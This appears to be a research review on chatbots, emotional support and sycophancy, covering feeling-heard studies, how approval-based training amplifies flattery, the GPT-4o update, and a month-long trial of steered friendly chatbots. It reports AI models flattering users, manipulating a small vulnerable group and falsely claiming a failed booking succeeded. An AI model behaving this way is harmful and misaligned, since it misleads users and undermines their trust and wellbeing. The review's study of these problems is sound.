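A narrower comparison avoids most of these problems. Two women feel equally well understood this evening, one by a friend who will still be worrying about her tomorrow and the other by a program that won't. Neither has any false beliefs. Anyone who thinks the first woman is better off must think something matters besides the feeling.

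### Feeling heard and being known

Psychologists call the experience in that example "feeling heard", the sense that someone understands, accepts and values you. It is a state of mind, and one good reply from a stranger can produce it. Being known depends on someone else having an accurate picture of you, keeping it up to date and caring how you are. A father may know his teenage son thoroughly even though the son is sure that nobody understands him.

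*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) separated the effect of a reply's wording from the effect of believing that a person wrote it. About 500 people described a complicated situation in their lives. Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote replies to some of them, and people recruited online wrote replies of similar length to the others. The researchers told each participant, sometimes falsely, that the reply came from a human or from Bing Chat.

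The averages below come from *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course that reanalyses open data from 455 participants. On a seven-point scale of feeling heard, replies written by AI averaged 5.74 and those written by people 5.17. But replies labelled as AI averaged 5.13, whoever wrote them, and those labelled as human 5.81. The effects of author and label were almost completely independent, so these averages imply roughly the following scores for each combination.

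| Who wrote the reply | AI label | Human label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| A person | 4.8 | 5.5 |

When replies were labeled accurately, AI and human replies were about equally good at making people feel heard. In USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*, Wakslak says that the advantage of AI replies and the penalty for the AI label "essentially cancel each other out", and that the penalty was smaller among people who liked AI. People felt most heard when they got AI replies that they wrongly believed were human, which is a small-scale version of the experience machine.

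The AI label also lowered some ratings more than others. It took 0.32 points off people's ratings of how accurately the reply reflected what they had said, 0.68 off how heard they felt, and 0.93 off how connected they felt to the responder. People who thought a machine had replied still mostly agreed that it had got their situation right.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same penalty for replies labelled as AI in nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote every reply, and only the label varied. People found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. They gave lower ratings when they suspected that the supposed human had used AI. The difference came mostly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, which mean least if no person feels them. Some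 participants would have waited days or weeks for a human reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*.

The penalty is moderate, at about half a standard deviation in Yin's data. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants rated a doctor-style answer's empathy 0.27 standard deviations higher when it was labeled as human rather than AI. They rated answers credited to a human working with AI no higher than those credited to AI alone.

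Outside the laboratory, people usually know whether a reply comes from a human or an AI, and can choose between them. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose whether to receive a human or an AI reply to each of several imagined situations, and labelled the replies truthfully. In three studies, people chose the human 57%, 58% and 62% of the time, yet the AI replies made them feel more heard. These preferences are mild, and some people may have alternated out of curiosity.

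The AI's advantage depended on the human replies it was compared with. It was 0.84 points in the second study, where undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, and 0.21 in the third, which used human replies chosen for their quality, some written by trained crisis responders. However, using expert writers doesn't always reduce the AI's advantage. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), people responding to verbal harassment felt more heard by AI replies (5.43) than by those of human experts (4.15) or non-experts (4.39).

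All these human replies came from strangers, though, who didn't know the participants any more than the software did. Most participants read one short reply at a time, and Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human* notes that the exchanges in Rubin's studies were brief. The experiments are good evidence that software can make people feel heard about as well as a kind stranger can. None of them compared a chatbot with someone who had known the participant for decades, such as a sister, which is the comparison that matters for the need to be known.

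If the label penalty disappeared as people got used to AI, that wouldn't settle much either. People would feel heard more easily, but nobody would know them any better. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy is worth something to a child whether or not the child believes in it. By the same reasoning, people's dislike of an AI label can't prove that the reply was worthless.

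People sometimes feel less anxious after hearing a supportive message if they believe it came from AI rather than a person. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) asked 600 people to imagine being late for work and played them a recording of a rude supervisor. Everyone then heard the same supportive message, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI. Those who thought it came from AI worried less about being judged than those who thought it came from a colleague (3.00 against 3.45 out of 5) and were less anxious (3.19 against 3.73). A second study, with 1,099 people, found that AI also had an advantage over a stranger on a support hotline. Both studies used a minor, imagined upset and measured feelings immediately afterwards.

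These results fit with Yin's and Rubin's better than they seem to. Someone who cares what happens to you can also think badly of you. If people believe that AI does neither, they will feel safe admitting something embarrassing to it but find its sympathy a little hollow.

### Does a connection have to be mutual?

The main argument that software can't meet the need is that meaningful connection requires someone who knows the person and cares about her, and current AI systems don't know or care about anybody. If both premises are true, these systems can't supply meaningful connection, however good their replies are. Critics have challenged each premise.

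O'Driscoll and Dechant argue in *Processed Empathy* that AI doesn't care. They say living things care because they can suffer and die, and software can do neither. They borrow the example of a computer that simulates a rainstorm and never gets wet. But a computer that simulates addition does add, and nobody has established whether caring is more like getting wet or more like adding. It is also unclear why concern for others should depend on being mortal, since a mother who learned that she would live forever would presumably still worry about her child.

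Other researchers assert that AI systems do not care, without defending the claim at length. Kirk and colleagues say that AI behaviour is not currently conscious or emotionally driven in the way that human relationships are, and Wenger and colleagues call AI empathy "fake". They may well be right, but there is no accepted test. A model's own words are poor evidence, because a system trained on human writing would produce caring sentences whether or not it cared. A more careful premise is that nobody has good evidence that present systems care. This supports the more modest conclusion that nobody has good reason to believe these systems supply meaningful connection.

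This uncertainty supports the case for companion products less than one might expect. Even if a model had some kind of inner life, it might not care about this woman. The same model holds a vast number of conversations at once, and unless the product has a memory feature, nothing from one evening's conversation carries over to the next.

It is easier to accept that a chatbot knows a user than that it cares about her. If it remembers her sister's name and last week's quarrel, it knows a fair amount about her in the ordinary sense. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes Liv, an AI agent that Borges built and added to group chats with his friends. One friend posted a photo of her baby and was hurt when Liv didn't react. She asked it why, adding that he already had two little teeth. The photo was in Liv's memory, so in a sense Liv knew about the baby, but she had wanted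 him to matter to it.

Shi (2026) argues in *Relational Co-Adaptation in Emotionally Supportive AI* that companions make no demands and impose no burden of mutual care, so users get attention without having to give any. This objection depends less on what goes on inside the companions than on what users do: if relatedness includes looking after others, as it does in self-determination theory, half of it is missing. Some companions do express needs, and De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that this draws on people's urge to protect, which companies can exploit. Users may then feel needed, but if the distress is simulated, their care benefits no one. Wolf's doubts about the goldfish would then apply more strongly, since a goldfish benefits from being fed.

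One objection to the other premise, that connection has to be mutual, is that people value many one-sided bonds. They love novels, talk to their dogs and visit graves. In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl called the bonds that audiences form with television performers who don't know them "parasocial". Borges and Gill acknowledge that the term fits chatbots imperfectly, because a chatbot answers the individual user and can remember her. De Freitas reports that Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except family, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet.

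These examples show that a one-sided bond can be worth having, but they don't all show that it can replace a mutual one. A dog recognises its owner and is pleased to see her. The dead person whose grave she visits once knew her and cared about her. A novel may describe her loneliness better than any friend could, but few readers think the novel knows them. Readers still get consolation and insight from books, so books may be the best comparison for a chatbot, although a chatbot answers as though it knew the reader.

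If "meaningful connection" just means a relationship in which someone knows you and you matter to them, the premise is true by definition. But that doesn't settle how badly people fare when they have a chatbot and no such relationship, or how much a chatbot can make up for the lack. Answering those questions requires evidence about loneliness over months.

Many users are sure they get something valuable. Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 people recruited from Reddit forums about AI companions. One described waking at night unsure whether she was having an asthma attack or an anxiety attack, with no friend or therapist to call. Another, recently divorced, dealt with more than a hundred people a day at work but missed deeper, "I know you" conversation, and said the companion "kind of fills the void". People who had tried companions and given up on them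 were less likely to be in those forums, so the interviews can't show how common such experiences are.

The two cases also differ in what the person needed. Someone panicking at two in the morning needs to calm down, and software may help with that whether or not it cares about them. The divorced user wanted someone who knew them. That user's report is good evidence that the conversations comforted them, but weaker evidence that the conversations met this need, because a person can feel satisfied by a substitute and still lack what they need.

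Shi doubts that such reports show what people would freely choose. Older people often turn to AI because their family is asleep or they don't want to be a burden, and Shi argues that preferences formed with so few alternatives aren't free. But someone with few options may be right that the chatbot is a good one and still have nobody who would notice if she stopped writing to it.

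## How training on approval makes chatbots please and befriend

A chatbot that keeps a lonely person company is warm partly because people preferred warm replies during its training. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on raters' choices between pairs of replies, then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This can produce a flattering chatbot even if nobody involved wants one.

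### From ratings to a reward

Reward models commonly use a formula named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two replies, then:

Chance that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the chance that a rater chooses A is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. In training, the software starts with the raters' choices and searches for the scores that make those choices most likely.

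Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she skipped her sister's birthday dinner because she was tired, and her sister won't answer her messages. Reply A says that she was right to look after herself and that a caring sister would understand. Reply B says that she clearly needed the rest but that the dinner probably mattered to her sister, and suggests ringing to apologise. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer A, whatever their reasons, the formula gives A a lead of about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40.

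Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on such scores. Developers usually aim for high rewards while keeping the chatbot fairly close to its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(*βr*), where *β* measures how hard the training pushes for reward. If the chatbot originally gave replies A and B equally often, the result is:

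| Training pressure (*β*) | How often the chatbot gives reply A |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

At a pressure of 1, the chatbot takes the woman's side as often as the raters did. At 10, it takes her side almost every time, and the 40 raters who preferred the other reply hardly influence what she reads.

Shapira and colleagues prove that light training makes a chatbot more sycophantic if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. Under heavier training, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can have the same effect, even if correcting replies score higher on average. The effect nearly vanishes if the chatbot was already sure of its answer, because it then gives almost no agreeing replies for the training to favour. Chatbots are presumably much surer about arithmetic than about family relationships.

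As a remedy, they propose subtracting just enough from the score of agreeing replies that training no longer makes them more common. In the example, taking 0.41 off reply A's score would return it to 50%. But their theory concerns agreement with false beliefs, so someone has to establish that the user is wrong, which is hard in a family quarrel.

### What a rater can't see

Raters seem to favour agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises Sharma and colleagues' analysis of existing comparisons, in which people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views.

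Raters also judge replies before their longer-term effects appear. If reply B is better, the benefit comes when the sisters make up, long after the rater has moved on. Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) call this "alignment myopia". In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, they argue that comfort and relief show up in ratings immediately, while any loss of patience with other people does not. They review other people's research and do not test the claim, but the month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues offers some support. In the first conversation, people rated chatbots that acted like friends 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than more distant ones. That lead shrank over the following weeks, and people never found the friendlier chatbots noticeably more helpful.

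Ratings from ordinary users are probably more biased than those from paid raters. A paid rater follows instructions and reads about someone else's quarrel, while a user who presses the thumbs-up is rating a chatbot that has just taken their side. Companies still have good reasons to use user ratings, because they cost nothing to collect and come from the people the product is for.

### The GPT-4o update

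OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included newer training data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company thinks that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

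The update reached all users on Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

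OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and the automated tests looked good. But none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy, even though its published rules for its models already discouraged it. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy and to let worries about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

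Neither account mentions return visits. For the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test had preferred this version's replies and had been more likely to come back each day. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to validate people and keep conversations going, but OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics. The version that OpenAI restored also had this problem. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained were too sycophantic.

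OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". A spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the newspaper that the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive, and that it tracks return visits because they show the product is "useful enough to come back to". Return visits are often a fair sign of usefulness, but in this case OpenAI withdrew the version that had more of them within days because of how it treated people.

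The evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were to blame for the flattery comes from OpenAI's own investigation, which it described as an early assessment. OpenAI has not published a comparison with the same update trained without those ratings. The testers also liked a version that the most vocal users hated as soon as it came out, which is a little odd. People who complain online may have different tastes from most users, or flattery may be pleasant in one reply but grating by the fiftieth, which ratings of single replies would miss.

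### Pleasing the people who are easiest to please

OpenAI's users noticed the flattery quickly because so many of them received it. Six months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) had described a version of the problem that would be much harder to notice.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting the chatbot acted as a therapist, and users said they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it within a few rounds of training.

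The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible in this way. Their background notes suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. This follows from the training objective, because the model earns the highest total score by giving each group whatever that group rewards. The researchers assumed the 2% figure rather than estimating it, but 2% of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 would have been 10 million people.

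Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original. The safeguards had mixed results:

- Adding ordinary safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests.
- Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In one where the chatbot had to book tickets with a faulty tool, the unfiltered version learned to say that the booking had gone through. The filtered version stopped doing this and learned to talk people out of the trip.

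Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which was about three times the size of the Llama model. All of these models are small and old by current standards, and the simulated users gave feedback that rewarded manipulation. At about the same time, Wen and colleagues studied real raters and found a milder effect: training on their approval led models to convince people that wrong answers were right. A later theory from Shapira and colleagues explains why biased ratings lead to biased behaviour, and the GPT-4o update suggests that thumbs-up data can have this effect in a real product. The evidence that training leads models to single out vulnerable people still comes from simulations.

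### Advice that takes the user's side

Approval training can go wrong in this way only if people like replies that serve them badly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using advice about personal conflicts.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

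In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either backed them or disapproved of what they had done. The differences below are on seven-point scales.

| Participant's rating | Difference when the chatbot backed them |
| --- | --- |
| I was in the right | +1.04 |
| I'm willing to repair things | −0.49 |
| The replies were good | +0.46 |
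| I'd use this chatbot again | +0.61 |

Cheng and colleagues also had people write to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received replies that took their side. Participants often described the agreeable chatbots as "objective" or "fair", and people who can't tell that a chatbot is flattering them can't rate it lower for that.

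The effect would probably look smaller if the comparison were with a neutral chatbot instead of a disapproving one, because some of the gap may come from criticism making people contrite. Also, nobody checked who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some of those who felt more in the right may have been correct. The two experiments with imagined disputes avoid that problem, because the forum had already ruled against the person whose part the participants played. The effect on feeling in the right was larger in those experiments.

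Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared sycophantic chatbots with a neutral one and found less evidence of damage to judgement. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In a separate trial, three weeks of conversations had no measurable effect on participants' intellectual humility. They became slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent just as much time with them.

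The finding that people like sycophantic chatbots held up better. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In another of their experiments, people rated a sycophantic chatbot well above a neutral one for emotional support but no higher for information. Even a small majority preference may have a strong effect, since the two-reply example started from a majority of 60%.

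### From pleasing to befriending

A chatbot can be friendly without agreeing. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants got the same advice in either a warm, humanlike style or a flat, machinelike one. The style made no difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. A developer could therefore, in principle, make a chatbot less flattering without making it less warm.

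Chatbots have been getting friendlier. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025. They had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour, such as when a chatbot claims to have feelings, talks about itself or shows a personal interest in the user. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21).

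A single model did all the scoring, so the exact size of the rise depends on how it rates friendliness. The trend also doesn't show that approval training caused the rise. Some of it may have been deliberate, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's tone team had spent years turning ChatGPT from a "prudent robot" into a warm, empathetic friend. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a team may well choose a warmer voice because users like it.

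Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, tested how models respond when a user invites a bond. Their benchmark has 368 prompts covering 31 kinds of behaviour, mostly drawn from Reddit posts about AI companions. In one prompt, the user tells the model that it is the only one who truly understands them. Google's Gemma-3 replied that this "really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)", while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 thanked the user and encouraged them to look after their human relationships too.

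All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries. Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Claude was the most likely to resist when users treated it as a friend or partner, but it set few boundaries with users who mentioned loneliness, grief or mental illness. OpenAI's o3-mini set more with these users. The researchers conclude that models tend to set fewer boundaries when users are most vulnerable.

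That judgement may be too harsh. Claude told a user with anxiety and depression that their feelings were "valid and important", as a good friend might. The paper contrasts this answer with one that recommends professional help. But the benchmark tests only one reply at a time, so it can't distinguish a model that comforts someone first and suggests help later from one that never suggests it.

### Has sycophancy fallen?

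At least one company has reduced sycophancy in its models. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Anthropic used these findings to make training data for its next models. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance and also improved on other subjects.

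The industry as a whole seems to be doing worse on sycophancy. The Russian magazine TechInsider reported on a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models had changed over the years. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. But three had grown, including the tendency to agree with the user. This is compatible with Anthropic's result, because Anthropic compared two versions of its own model after training specifically against the problem. Its result is good evidence that developers can reduce sycophancy, but it doesn't show that most have.

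They also have a commercial reason to hesitate. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less than GPT-4o, a model it later decided to retire (Fortune, 2026). Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

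## Liking, wanting and dependence

Some users missed GPT-4o as they would a friend. People can miss a product because they enjoyed it, or because they feel a pull towards it that has little to do with enjoyment. Psychologists call the pleasure of an experience "liking" and the drive to seek it out or prolong it "wanting". The two usually rise and fall together. The best-known exception is addiction, in which people may want a drug intensely long after it stops giving them pleasure, as *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* explains.

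Much of the evidence comes from research on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. In the 1980s most researchers thought dopamine produced pleasure. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, who developed the main theory of wanting, recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that they thought so too. But drugs can make the dopamine system more sensitive. If dopamine produced pleasure, people with an addiction should then enjoy each dose more and get by on less, and nobody thought addiction worked like that. Experiments with rats later separated wanting from enjoyment. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, rats with raised dopamine ran more eagerly towards sweet food and ate more of it, but did not reliably show more signs of enjoying it.

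Edmund Rolls disputes the idea that the brain handles liking and wanting separately. He argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that whatever marks something as a reward explains both the effort to get it and the feeling of getting it. For a chatbot company, though, the practical question is whether users can enjoy the product less while wanting to return just as much or more.

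A usage count can't distinguish liking from wanting. Suppose two people open a companion app every evening for a month. One looks forward to it more each week, while the other finds the conversations increasingly stale but feels uneasy on an evening without them. The company records thirty visits from each. An app that makes it awkward to leave could also lengthen their sessions without increasing liking or wanting. Thumbs-up ratings are closer to a measure of liking, so a company could look for users whose ratings fall while their visits hold steady. But people rate few of the replies they read, and someone who is losing interest may stop rating them.

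### A month with friendlier and colder chatbots

Kirk and colleagues designed their month-long British trial to test whether liking and wanting diverge when people talk to a chatbot regularly. They needed several versions of one chatbot that differed, as far as possible, only in how much they tried to befriend the user.

They used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Researchers can change how the model behaves by adding another list of numbers, called a steering vector, at one of those layers:

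New activations = old activations + *λ* × *v*

Here *v* is the steering vector, and *λ* sets the strength and direction of the steering. Kirk and colleagues trained *v* on about 16,000 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply tried to build a relationship and the other avoided it. Adding the vector makes relationship-building replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. The trial set *λ* to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The chatbot was warmest and most personal at 1, cold and formal at −1, and ordinary Llama at 0.

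Written instructions can also set a chatbot's tone, but users can change it by asking. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, chatbots with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while steered chatbots shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

However, steering the model to be friendlier also made it more sycophantic. Its scores on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a *λ* of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of *λ*, but flattery may still explain some of the apparent effect of friendliness.

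Of the 2,028 adults who enrolled, 1,996 had at least one conversation, and 91% of those stayed to the end. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal and emotional subjects or British policy debates, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

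The table compares the two friendly settings with the two cold ones, using 100-point scales.

| Participant's rating | Friendly minus cold |
| --- | --- |
| Engaging, first conversation | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 |
| The chatbot understands me | +10.3 |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

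The friendly chatbots' lead in engagingness shrank because their ratings fell by 0.17 points per conversation while the cold chatbots' ratings rose by 0.19. At those rates, a gap of about seven points would close over nineteen conversations.

By contrast, sadness at the end of the week, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose by 1.9 points a week across all the chatbots, and slightly faster with the friendlier ones. This need not be a bad sign because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, couples also lose their early excitement while their attachment deepens. But a deepening relationship should also make people feel better understood, and the participants felt less understood over time, especially by the friendlier chatbots.

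The researchers also observed what participants did, because people don't always report their feelings accurately. At the end of the month, they told participants that the servers would shut down and that they could either finish at once or spend some extra, unpaid time saying goodbye. Of the participants, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice those for people who had used the chatbot only once. Friendliness doesn't fully explain the goodbyes, because the coldest chatbot also got a fair number, and on average the friendly versions got no more than the cold ones. About 16% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

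The friendly chatbots had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. The difference between friendly and cold chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but a small benefit or harm over four weeks. Participants felt slightly better straight after talking to a friendly chatbot than after talking to a cold one, but this boost faded over the month.

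People who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group had improved and the personal group had not changed, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that the personal conversations were a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. The evidence is weak, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, and it isn't obvious why arguing about policy with a chatbot should improve anyone's emotional health.

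The trial provides good evidence about what friendliness adds to a chatbot. Because of the lack of random assignment, it provides much weaker evidence about whether using any chatbot for a month is better than using none, which other trials have tested more directly.

### Why the peak matters

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship were all highest at a moderately friendly setting (*λ* = 0.5) and lower at the friendliest (*λ* = 1). Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel around robots that look almost human. They suggest that people recoil when software shows too much emotion or claims to have had life experiences. The friendliest chatbot still wrote coherently, so garbled replies don't explain the drop. Five settings are too few to locate the peak precisely.

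The median leading model released in 2025 was about as friendly as Llama with a *λ* of 0.28. Suppose a company started there, tested slightly friendlier versions and kept each one that users found more engaging. It would stop near 0.5, because friendlier versions would be less engaging. Users also become most attached at about that level, so the company would maximise attachment without trying to.

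### The people who wanted it more and liked it less

Kirk and colleagues also fitted trends in liking and wanting for each participant. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging the person found the chatbot, and wanting by sadness at the end of the week.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The largest group came to like and want the chatbot more, as one would expect of a product that suits people. Another 18.1% came to like and want it less. Kirk and colleagues describe the 13.8% who liked it more but wanted it less as showing "healthy satiation". They see signs of developing dependency in the 23% who wanted it more but liked it less.

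That 23% is less alarming than it sounds. The researchers classified people by whether each trend went up or down, so a very slight change could count. Wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%, so if the two were unrelated, about 28% would show both changes by chance (0.68 × 0.41). The actual share was 23% because liking and wanting tended to move together.

The differences between the randomly assigned groups are more informative. Kirk and colleagues report them as a "number needed to harm", a medical measure of how many people must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk. The number was 23 for friendly chatbots compared with cold ones, a difference of about 4 percentage points, and also 23 for personal conversations compared with policy debates. It was 11, or about 9 percentage points, for people who had both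 a friendly chatbot and personal conversations compared with those who had neither.

The figure of 11 is more relevant to companion products, which combine friendliness with personal conversation. It is also better supported. If friendliness made no difference, chance would produce a result as strong as the one behind the 11 only about once in 500 trials, compared with about once in 40 for the first 23. In both cases, "harm" means a pattern of ratings, not an illness or a lost friendship.

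Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting. Participants rated their agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." A person can feel sad to finish a novel without wanting to reread it. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot, so some of the 23% may just have been sad that it was ending.

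The trial couldn't detect compulsive use because the researchers decided when people chatted and paid them for it. Its ten-minute chats on topics from a menu were also very different from spending two hours at night talking about whatever is keeping someone awake. The model, Llama-3.1-70B, was released in 2024 and is far smaller than leading models. A more capable chatbot might hold people's interest for longer, which would reduce the gap between liking and wanting, or it might make them more attached.

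### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Kirk and colleagues doubt that addiction is the right comparison for what they found. A larger dose of a drug usually deepens dependence, whereas the friendliest chatbot put people off. They think a better description is displacement, in which time with a chatbot crowds out healthier activities. They add that reports of mental health crises suggest a greater danger for vulnerable users.

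Other researchers do use the language of addiction. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes how Shen and colleagues compared 334 Reddit posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. Some posters couldn't stop thinking about a chatbot or became anxious when they tried to quit. Others said their work, studies or relationships had suffered, and one described chest pain when not chatting. The posts fell into three main patterns: role play and fantasy worlds, emotional attachment, and endless rounds of questions and answers.

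Treuer and Incze (2026) propose a behavioural addiction framework for heavy chatbot use in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*. They are especially concerned about people vulnerable to psychosis, whose false beliefs a chatbot may reinforce.

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argue against the addiction label in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*. They counted at least four questionnaires for measuring ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. Enthusiasm can look like addiction under such criteria. A keen gardener, for example, thinks about the garden at work and gets restless in a wet week. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and trouble functioning in daily life. They concluded that research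 on chatbots did not provide this evidence, and warned that the label could lead to needless treatment and excessive regulation.

Their paper predates Kirk's trial, which would not meet their standard. The trial recorded sadness at parting, did not test whether people could control their use, and found no harm to health from the friendlier chatbots. The Reddit posts come closer, since some describe loss of control and damage to daily life. They are good evidence that such cases exist, but they can't show how common the cases are, because people who are struggling have more reason to post.

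Later research is still mostly weak. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 51 papers, 22 of which reported original data. Yan rated the evidence as lower in value in 16 of those 22 and as moderate in the other six. Yan worked alone and did not keep complete records of the searches, so the review may have missed relevant papers. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another review, notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots.

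Researchers also use "dependence" to mean different things. A student who can't start an essay without ChatGPT and a widower who can't sleep until he has talked to Replika might both count as dependent, although they have different problems and would need different help.

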